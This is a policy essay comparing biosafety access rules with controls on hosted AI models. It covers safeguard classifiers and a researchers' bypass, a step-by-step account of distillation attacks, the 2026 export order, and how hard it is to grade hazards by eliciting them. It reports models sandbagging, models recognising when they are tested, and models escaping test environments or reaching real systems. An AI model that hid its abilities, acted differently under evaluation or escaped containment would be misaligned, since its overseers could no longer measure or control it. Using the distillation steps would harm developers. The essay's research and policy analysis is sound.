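Access rules can control who has an item, who uses it or who receives what it produces. For pathogens and nuclear material, governments concentrate on possession. A microbiologist can't experiment on anthrax without a culture, so a rule about who may hold cultures also determines who may do the experiments.

Some people benefit from dangerous items they never hold. A hospital can send a patient's sample to a registered laboratory, which compares it with its own pathogen stocks and returns a written result. A household can run its lights on electricity from a reactor. Regulators have little reason to vet these people, because nobody can grow anthrax from a test result or build a bomb from electricity.

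Using a secret is nearly the same as possessing it, because once an analyst has read a file, her agency can't take the knowledge back.

People can use a hosted model without possessing it, as with the reactor, but its output can be as dangerous as a secret. An attacker who gets working attack code from a model can use that code no matter how well the developer guards the weights.

### What a developer can see and stop

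The select agent programme learns what laboratories do with their pathogens mainly from reports and inspections, whereas a developer that hosts its own model handles every request. The developer can record requests, refuse some of them, limit how many each user makes and close an account at once.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Fable 5 is a good example. The company released it on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 and block those that look like harmful hacking. After researchers at Amazon found a way around these checks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops their technique in over 99% of cases. It could add this classifier after release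 without asking customers to install or return anything. However, the new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic also keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study attempts to get past the safeguards. It acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy has drawbacks for its relations with customers. A law firm or a hospital, for instance, may not want to send confidential material to a service that stores it.

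A developer can learn more from records of this kind than an inspector would normally see. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher outside the United States who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic could tell from the messages that the plan was at an early stage, that the group probably had the virus, and that the researcher had used only Anthropic's weakest models. Another user, who was redesigning toxins, used Claude to help write quarterly progress reports for a state research programme and asked it to keep the descriptions vague.

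A host can end someone's use of a model by closing their account, which is much easier than a supplier taking back a virus. But the host can't take back answers it has already given, just as an agency can't make the analyst forget a file. The bird flu researcher had already received several weeks of help, although Anthropic judged that most of it was clerical.

### Who is sending the requests

The select agent programme tracks fewer than 9,000 people, while Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions. Many of these users reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, or through other companies' products, so the account holder is often not the person asking the question.

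Sometimes people talk to a model without knowing it. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese studio had been using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. The studio had told users that everyone on the service was human, and Claude talked to at least 25,000 of them in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

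Resellers and thieves make it even harder to identify users. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller that was passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used it to draft a grant application in about an hour for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. In another case, criminals stole an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model, and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests sent with a stolen key appear to the host to come from the key's rightful owner.

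A host therefore sees much more of what people do than a laboratory regulator does, but knows much less about who they are. It can learn more by checking identities, though this makes the service less private and less convenient. Even then, an approved customer can lend out an account or have it stolen.

### How distillation works

Using a model can also give someone part of what they would get by possessing it. The method is distillation, which DeepSeek used to make the small models that people ran at home in place of R1. It is common and legitimate when a company trains the new model, the "student", on the answers of a "teacher" that it owns. When the teacher belongs to a competitor who hasn't given permission, the process runs roughly as follows:

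1. The company writes prompts for the skill it wants to copy, such as repairing faulty programs.
2. It sends them to the teacher through many accounts and saves the answers.
3. It discards the bad answers. With programs, it can run the code and keep what works.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the rest. At each point in an answer, the student gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that the teacher chose.
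5. It tests the student, finds out what it still does badly and writes more prompts.

The student's error on each token is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's token. If that probability was 2%, the error is 3.9, and if training raises it to 60%, the error falls to 0.5. Repeating these adjustments over millions of answers teaches the student to respond much as the teacher would, including to prompts that neither has seen before.

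The teacher's written reasoning is especially valuable because it contains the steps as well as the result. Distillers try to trick Claude into revealing its reasoning, and Anthropic tries to prevent them from getting it. A distiller with grey-box access to the teacher's probabilities could learn more from each answer, which gives developers another reason to be careful about who can see those probabilities.

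Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, and it switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

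The numbers have since grown. In June, according to Lawfare, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The latest figures are from September, when Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together.

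The spring campaign averaged about 26 exchanges a day per account, no more than a busy office worker might send, so only a very strict limit on each account would have stopped it. The summer peak was as many as 850 a day per account if the traffic was evenly spread. That is easier to notice, although a programmer running several AI agents could plausibly reach it too.

Some distillers also get exchanges from people who don't know they are helping. Reseller services often save their customers' conversations with American models, and Chinese companies buy these records. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports a more direct method. Anthropic said Moonshot had forwarded requests from users of its own Kimi service to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's. In ten days it relayed almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 accounts.

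These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions, and it has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. However, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory in September. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the agencies found that Chinese companies had spread their requests across several model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to avoid detection. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this.

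### How much a distiller gets

Distillation gives a company a new model rather than the teacher's weights. The new model learns whatever skills the company's prompts cover, and the company has to supply the computing power and a capable student model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April 2026 memo in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, doubted that, as defences against distillation improved, models built this way would prove reliable. He had an obvious reason to discourage distillation, but his doubt is reasonable. The number of exchanges a company had with Claude measures how hard it tried to copy Claude, not how much its own model improved.

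Still, the distiller fully possesses the student. It can run the student without anyone watching, and Anthropic warns that such a model is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. It can also publish the weights, as Moonshot does with its Kimi models. Anyone can then download a model with an imperfect copy of an ability that began on a guarded server.

Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of weights but do little against distillation, because the distiller takes only answers, which the service exists to send. Restricting who may use the model looks more promising, though vetting can't protect a product that a company wants to sell to everyone. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or its predecessor, neither of which was open to the public. That may be because it vetted the users, because the users were few enough to watch closely, or because it missed the attempts.

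### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government tried to control use of a hosted model by nationality. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered people inside the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including those on Anthropic's staff.

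Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He also threatened prompt civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to a Reuters report on the letter carried in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was the technique that Amazon's researchers had found, though the two sides disagreed about how serious it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that the company had refused.

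The order did not apply to American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in. To be sure of complying, it switched off both models for every customer. The select agent programme avoids this problem because it establishes who people are before they have access to a pathogen. A company that signs up customers with an email address and a payment card can't sort them by citizenship at short notice.

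Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fortune (2026) reports that it contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. This arrangement was much closer to the select agent system, with its registered institutions, and it avoided the need to check each user's nationality. But it suited Mythos 5, which already had a small group of vetted partners, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

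On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) quotes his post announcing that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, even for deemed exports. By then Anthropic had added the new classifier and promised the government more testing before future releases. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

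The episode shows how quickly a government can stop the use of a hosted model. Anthropic shut down two models within hours, whereas the recall of the 1957 influenza strain took weeks. But when a company can't tell its users apart, a shutdown can also affect people it wasn't aimed at. This order was aimed at foreigners, and Americans lost access too.

### Whether remote use is an export

Lutnick relied on export law, which Congress and the Commerce Department wrote mainly for things that cross borders or change hands. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any access to the running model. These correspond to possession, output and use, and the legal case differs for each.

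For the order to be lawful as a control on use, four claims had to be true:

1. The model is "technology" that the export rules cover.
2. Releasing such technology to a foreign person counts as an export, even inside the United States.
3. Letting a person use the model remotely releases it to that person.
4. The danger justifies requiring a licence for every foreign person in the world.

The least controversial rule covers releases inside the United States. If a company in California gives controlled designs to a Brazilian engineer there, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, known as a deemed export. A foreign employee who works directly with Anthropic's weights probably receives technology in this sense. But a control on weights alone would not have applied to ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

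It is less clear whether the model counts as covered technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of some models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick didn't specify which item.

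Most of the dispute is about whether remote use is a release. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter. Commerce added in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, and that theoretical or potential access isn't enough. A Fable 5 customer sees answers, but not the weights, the architecture or the source code.

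The House of Representatives also seemed to think that Commerce lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' remote use of restricted American technology. The bill was still pending in June. This is useful but not conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

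Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipates that the government would point to distillation, in which a company copies a model's abilities by questioning it. If a foreign company can do this, then letting it ask questions gives away the technology, even though no file leaves the server. The essay replies that the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. Object code is the version of a program that computers run, converted from the source code that programmers write. People can barely follow it, but a skilled engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to something like the source. The essay argues that the chance of distillation likewise shouldn't turn answering prompts into a release.

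The comparison is strong for foreign users inside the United States, but it has two weaknesses. First, sending object code abroad can still be an export, so the exclusion doesn't settle how the rules treat a customer in another country. The three advisory opinions are better evidence for that customer. Second, distillation is a real possibility, since Anthropic had told senators about Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges two days before the order.

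Even so, distillation supports a narrower rule than the one Lutnick imposed, because it takes huge numbers of exchanges and a separate training run. A lawyer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract hasn't received the model in any useful sense. Limits on bulk use, or a licence requirement for companies that build competing models, would fit the danger better than a rule covering every prompt from every foreigner.

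Rozenshtein raises another argument for the government. An individual answer might itself be "technology" if it contains information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This argument avoids the question of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than any class of answers, and most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with controlled items. To justify blocking them all, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop the dangerous ones.

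### The case for the government's reading

The government's position fits the purpose of export controls better than it fits their wording. The controls exist to stop hostile armed forces and intelligence services from gaining dangerous abilities. A foreign intelligence officer with a Fable 5 account and a way past its safeguards could gain such an ability without having the weights. If the law covers only possession, he can legally obtain through a web page much of what the government forbids a company to ship to him. When Commerce wrote its opinions on remote software, that software couldn't find security flaws and write code to exploit them.

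Mayer Brown is sceptical of the legal theory but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face. The 2018 export control statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, although Commerce had never used that power before. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict certain cloud-based services. Those sanctions rest on a different statute, so they can't give Commerce authority it may lack, but they show that a government can control use directly when its laws allow it.

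The breadth of the order is harder to defend. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but he applied it to Canadians and Japanese as well as Russians. Commerce often sends private letters that impose licence requirements on a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters normally concern dealings with specific buyers, such as Chinese chip companies. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what standard he had applied and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). If they did, cutting off access to Fable 5 would have done little to keep those abilities from a foreign army.

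A lawsuit that might have settled some of this ended without a ruling on whether remote use is an export. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It asked a judge to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control statute. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Legion's lawyers discuss the dismissal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

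The government hasn't given up the claim. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the voluntary process for sharing them with the government before release.

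## Grading a hazard that is unknown until it is elicited

The US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after it went on sale, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous it was. A graded-access regime ought to settle that question first, since its third condition is that somebody can grade the hazard before work starts. The microbiologist's university does this when it chooses a biosafety level for her anthrax experiments. Grading is much harder for AI models, because nobody can tell what a model can do by inspecting its weights. People find out by getting it to do things, and they can easily miss an ability.

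### How the biosafety manual grades an organism

The US biosafety manual has a long chapter on particular organisms, *Section VIII—Agent Summary Statements*. A typical entry describes how the organism infects people, how often laboratory workers have caught it, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. It then recommends biosafety levels for different kinds of work. Four of the entries show how these factors combine.

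| Organism | How often it kills | How people catch it | Vaccine for people | Recommended level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brucella* bacteria | Less than 1% of cases | Often by inhaling it; 10 to 100 organisms can infect a laboratory animal | None licensed | BSL-3 for cultures |
| Anthrax bacterium | At least 80% of untreated cases if inhaled; under 1% of treated skin infections | Mostly through broken skin, rarely by inhaling spores | Yes | BSL-2 or BSL-3, depending on the work |
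| Rabies virus | Almost always, once symptoms appear | Mostly through bites; the known laboratory cases probably came from inhaling concentrated virus | Yes | BSL-2 for most work |
| Nipah virus | About 40% of cases in the first known outbreak | Not fully established | None | BSL-4 |

Rabies is far deadlier than *Brucella*, which seldom kills, but rabies usually needs a lower containment level. It rarely spreads through the air, staff can be vaccinated beforehand, and only two people are known to have caught it in a laboratory. A worker can catch *Brucella* just by sniffing a culture dish.

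A vaccine alone can change the level. Vaccinated staff may work with the Central European subtype of tick-borne encephalitis virus at BSL-3, but the Far Eastern subtype stays at BSL-4 because nobody has established that the vaccine works against it. Experience can also lower a level. West Nile virus had infected 15 laboratory workers by 1980, but the manual reports only three published cases from the past two decades and now recommends BSL-2.

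These grades are sometimes wrong. In 1997 a research assistant at an American primate centre was moving a caged macaque, a task considered low-risk, when fluid splashed the assistant's face. The fluid carried B virus, which is common in macaques, and the assistant died. The manual also describes its entries as only a starting point, since the risk depends on the size and concentration of a sample and on whether the strain resists drugs.

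Still, the university can learn a lot about anthrax before the microbiologist opens the vial, because other people have already measured the traits that matter, whereas a new AI model has no record of such measurements.

### What a failed test shows

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, using prompting, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives testers a practical target: the score the model could reach if they put in about as much effort as a motivated attacker would.

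Eliciting a hazard usually means removing safeguards first, since a refusal reveals little about what the model can do. OpenAI (2026) describes hacking tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute switched off the filters on OpenAI's model and gave it internet access so that it could download its own tools, as a human attacker would.

Success in such a test proves that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it, because other testers, different methods or more time might have elicited it. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test found and what the model can do. Its size is unknown by definition, and more work can always shrink it a little further. According to the Google DeepMind paper, there is no clear point at which testers have done enough.

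### Twenty failures

Part of the gap is due to luck. Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous task but succeeds, on average, only once in 100 attempts, and an evaluator tries the task 20 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. She will probably see no successes and may well report that the model can't do the task.

If each attempt at a task has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 500 times has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

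Twenty failures in a row are weak evidence that the model cannot succeed. A model that succeeds 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing all 20 attempts. To rule out a success rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need 299 failures in a row, and to rule out 0.1% she would need about 3,000. At a rate of 0.1%, the attacker with 500 attempts still has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

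When a model succeeds only rarely, the danger depends on whether the attacker can tell which attempt worked. Someone trying to break into a computer usually knows at once, but someone with 500 recipes for growing a virus, only one of them correct, may need weeks of laboratory work to check each one. Rare successes are therefore more worrying in hacking than in biology. The attempts also may not be independent. If the model fails because it lacks a particular fact, it will probably fail all 500 times.

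Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by splitting a task into steps. A model that gets each of five steps right 40% of the time completes the whole task in about 1% of attempts (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). Twenty attempts at each step would produce about eight successes per step, which would be easy to notice. However, an attacker can also split the task. If he can check each step and repeat only the ones that fail, he needs an average of 2.5 attempts per step, or about 13 short attempts in total, instead of about 100 attempts at the whole task.

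Charnock and colleagues point out that if an evaluator with grey-box access can see the probabilities behind a model's answers, she can estimate its performance directly instead of relying on samples. This works best for short answers, because a long task can be completed correctly in too many ways to add up their probabilities.

### What better elicitation has found

Language models can score much higher on tests of dangerous abilities when they are given tools. In 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, revisited a set of Meta tests that asked models to exploit errors in how programs handle memory. Models had done badly on them. Project Zero gave models of a similar generation a debugger, a way to run code, room to reason at length and several attempts. The best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder group. A hazard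 grade based on the first results would have been far too low.

Sometimes more computation is enough to elicit a hazardous capability. In 2026 the AI Security Institute ran hacking agents on simulated networks and varied how much text they could process. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved their results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker needs money to raise the limit, but no special skill.

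Other experiments test whether evaluators can find an ability that someone has deliberately hidden. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team fine-tuned five models, training some of them to perform below their ability under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones were underperforming, partly because those models imitated weaker ones convincingly.

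Fine-tuning worked better than questioning. After training on a single correct example of the task, the underperforming models consistently showed their full ability. Honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This is a problem for detecting deception, but it matters much less for grading, because an attacker can fine-tune either kind of model and the grade should reflect the ability that results.

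*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in models whose abilities were locked behind a password. Careful prompting recovered the hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability in the models with the strongest lock. Che and colleagues (2025) found that 16 steps of fine-tuning, a tiny amount of training, could undo the best methods tried for removing dangerous knowledge from models.

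Researchers built these hidden abilities on purpose, so the experiments can't show how often they occur in ordinary models. They do show which methods would find them, and the most reliable in both contests was fine-tuning, which an evaluator with ordinary black-box access cannot do.

### Models that recognise a test

A pathogen behaves the same way whether or not somebody is assessing it, but an AI model may not. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one test and one real conversation at random, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. The models tested are now well over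 a year old.

A model could recognise that it is being tested and still try just as hard. But if it behaves differently, testers measure how it acts when it thinks someone is watching, and more tests of the same kind won't correct the error. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also acknowledges that they may have stronger "covert capabilities", roughly the skill to act unnoticed.

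METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined this kind of evidence in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which considers the danger that a model might pursue aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

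Their reassurance therefore depends on measuring ability correctly. If testers have underestimated what the models can do, the main reason for calling the risk low is weaker.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's evidence about models that automate research. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much more access to private data for the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold. Two informed groups could thus examine the same models closely and still disagree about whether they had passed a threshold.

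### Grading by what a developer cannot rule out

Companies have responded to this uncertainty by adding protections when they cannot rule out a hazard, without waiting to prove that it exists. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. It said that it could no longer clearly rule out that need, as it had for every earlier model. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic considered this result uncomfortably close to its threshold, though it did rule out the need for ASL-4.

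Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

This approach sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a test is inconclusive, the public gets the stronger protections, and the developer has a reason to pay for better tests. Its weakness is that the grade may stop distinguishing between models. Anthropic could once show that a model was safe because it failed quick tests of biological knowledge, but its newer models pass them. If a developer can't rule out the danger for any new model, every new model gets the high grade, even if some are more dangerous than others.

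In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the company had determined that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own policy required it to pause development. The new precautions were also a response to a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. When OpenAI announced the pause, its largest planned runs of one kind of training were still on hold.

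The university chooses a biosafety level before the microbiologist starts work, but OpenAI discovered Astra's grade after building the model. Some of the precautions for that grade were therefore late, because staff and automated systems had already been working with the model. A developer can forecast a model's abilities from earlier models and from the computing power it plans to use, but these forecasts predict general ability better than they predict a particular dangerous skill.

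One of OpenAI's new rules requires staff to act on a hazard they can't rule out. If automated monitoring raises an alert during training or testing, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the run. The principle is more practical here than in grading a whole model, because the question is narrow and a mistake wastes hours instead of months.

### The circle between grade and access

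Under rules that tie access to hazard grades, a model must be graded before anyone can decide who gets deep access to it. But evaluators often need deep access to determine the grade. If a cautious developer offers only black-box access, evaluators may miss a dangerous ability and give the model a low grade, which would then seem to confirm that black-box access was enough.

The access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose for evaluators have this problem because they rise with the size of the jump in capability. Somebody has to judge the size of the jump before choosing the level, even though the evaluation is partly meant to measure it. Charnock and colleagues leave the question of when evaluators need deeper access to future research. As of January 2026, they knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model.

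Limited evaluation time can create a similar circular problem. With one to three weeks, evaluators can usually run existing tests but can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. A longer evaluation is most important for a model with an unfamiliar ability, but a developer that doesn't suspect the ability has little reason to delay the release.

The simplest of several partial solutions is for the developer to grade its own model, since it knows the model best, already has full access and needs nobody's permission. But a high grade costs the developer money, and outsiders can't easily tell an honest low grade from a careless one.

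Another option is to use easily measured signals to decide how closely to examine a model. If a new model used much more computing power than the last one or scores much higher on general tests, evaluators could get deeper access automatically. That would catch many large jumps in capability, but it could miss a model that is only slightly better overall and much better at one dangerous task. This is a real possibility when a developer trains heavily on programming.

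A third way is to separate evaluators' access from everyone else's. A few vetted evaluators could get deep access to every major model before it is graded, and the grade would then determine what other people may do. This removes the circularity, because the evaluators' access no longer depends on the grade. Laboratories do something similar with a suspicious powder, which they test at BSL-3 before they know whether it contains anthrax.

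METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. The pilot let outsiders examine systems that the public had not seen. However, the companies took part voluntarily, and a developer with something to hide could have declined.

The terms of access affect what reviewers can conclude. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions. They could judge whether the argument was convincing but could not test the models. METR had more data, which let it form its own view of whether the July models had crossed a threshold.

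Giving evaluators deep access creates security risks even when everyone involved is honest. In the summer of 2026, models that outside organisations were testing for hacking ability sometimes went beyond the tests and reached real systems, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and OpenAI both describe. Evaluators therefore need strong containment before they know how dangerous a model is.

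### Biology has unknown organisms too

A microbiologist could fairly object that this problem is familiar. When new viruses appear or researchers alter old ones, laboratories have to choose precautions before they have all the facts, so they start with strict ones and relax them later.

Nipah virus is at BSL-4 partly because of what the manual calls "unknown risks to laboratory workers" and because nobody has fully established how the virus spreads. Its relative Cedar virus looks much milder, yet work with it in a new kind of animal should start at ABSL-3, the counterpart of BSL-3 for animal work. If the animals show no illness and a risk assessment supports the change, researchers can move down to ABSL-2.

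Altered viruses get similar treatment. A virus made by combining parts of two others may behave differently from both, so researchers can't simply assign it the same containment level as its parents. *Section VIII—Agent Summary Statements* lists what they should compare, including how well the new virus multiplies and how sick it makes animals. Until they confirm that it is weaker, they should use the stricter of the parents' containment levels.

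Biological grades can also go out of date. An old influenza strain becomes more dangerous as the people who once caught it die and the population loses its immunity. The manual therefore tells laboratories to consider how many years ago a similar strain last circulated.

American policy has moved further towards judging research by what it might produce. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which includes work with a substantial risk of making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment, where the consequences for society could be serious. Before an agency can fund borderline work, an independent body must review the plan, normally within 90 days. If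 the work unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of banned research, the scientists must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

The objection shows that the third condition is too strict as stated. A graded-access regime can work before anyone knows the hazard if it has a safe provisional grade and a way to correct it. The comparison also suggests that a fine-tuned model or a combination of two models should not automatically inherit the grade of the models it came from.

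Provisional containment works well in biology for reasons that only partly apply to AI. A new virus usually has relatives that are a reasonable guide to how dangerous it is. AI models have relatives too, but their abilities can change quickly between versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was far better at hacking than Kimi K3, despite Moonshot's efforts to limit that skill, so a laboratory that judged the new version by the old one would have badly underestimated the risk.

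Biologists also have tests that can provide enough evidence to lower a pathogen's level. If several groups infect suitable animals with Cedar virus and none fall ill, that is strong evidence about what the virus does in those animals, and the result remains valid next year. But a new prompting method or better tools can make last year's test of an AI model obsolete, even if the model hasn't changed.

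Even in biology, restrictions can be too broad. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the new policy's broad categories could stop research that the country needs for future outbreaks (ASM (2026)). A provisional restriction that covers too much can prevent the research that would show where the danger lies.

### What a provisional high grade would cost

For AI, starting with a high grade would mean treating every major new model as dangerous until testers had good evidence that it wasn't. How burdensome that would be depends on what the grade restricts.

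Keeping the model from the public altogether would affect far more people than holding a new virus at BSL-4, which delays a few research groups. A leading AI model may have hundreds of millions of potential users, most of whom want help with something harmless. The delay also uses up much of a developer's lead. Under the European code, 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, is appropriate for most evaluations. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the first public closed model with the same general score. Delaying the closed model by another 28 days would have cut that lead to 36 days.

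A developer could instead release the model with strong safeguards and relax them later. Anthropic did roughly this with Opus 4, and it was much less burdensome because the extra filters targeted a narrow range of questions about weapons. An early 2025 version of those filters added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model and made it refuse 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary requests. The extra computing is a noticeable expense, but few customers would have seen any difference. Filters against hacking affect more people, as Anthropic found when its new classifier for Fable 5 blocked more harmless programming requests.

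Precautions during training also cost money. OpenAI expects its new controls to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training, according to Forlini. For a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, the extra computing could cost a very large sum, though still much less than not training the model at all.

If only the developer's staff get deep access to a model with a high provisional grade, outside researchers can't do the experiments that might justify a lower one. Biologists avoid this problem because qualified people can study the most dangerous organisms in BSL-4 laboratories. AI researchers would need something similar, such as secure facilities where approved outsiders can fine-tune a model without taking a copy away. Otherwise the provisional grade could become permanent because nobody could challenge it.

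Developers would also need a rule for lowering a model's grade. The rule can't require proof that the model lacks an ability, because no test provides it. Developers could specify an attacker's budget, skills and number of attempts in advance, and lower the grade if evaluators with at least those resources failed to elicit the ability. Evaluators would repeat the tests when better tools appeared. Some risk would remain from attackers who were richer or luckier than the specified one, but people could at least argue about whether the specification was reasonable.

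A mistake under such a rule is tolerable for a hosted model, because the developer can raise the grade and tighten the filters the same day. Raising the grade would achieve little once the model's weights are public. Before publishing weights, a developer therefore has to allow for years of fine-tuning by strangers, with tools that its own testers don't yet have.

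## When defenders and attackers need the same access

Even a correct grade would not show who should have access to a model that is good at finding software flaws, because people who protect computers and people who break into them both want to find flaws. The fourth condition for a graded-access regime is that a reviewer or an inspector can tell permitted work from forbidden work. This is often possible with pathogens, but in software security the two can look identical until somebody uses the result.

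### An item, an activity and an output

The term "dual-use" covers several situations that call for different rules. A dual-use *item* has good and bad uses. A culture of anthrax can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, but the two projects soon diverge, because a vaccine developer doesn't need large quantities of dried spores. A regulator can therefore let people have the item and check what they do with it.

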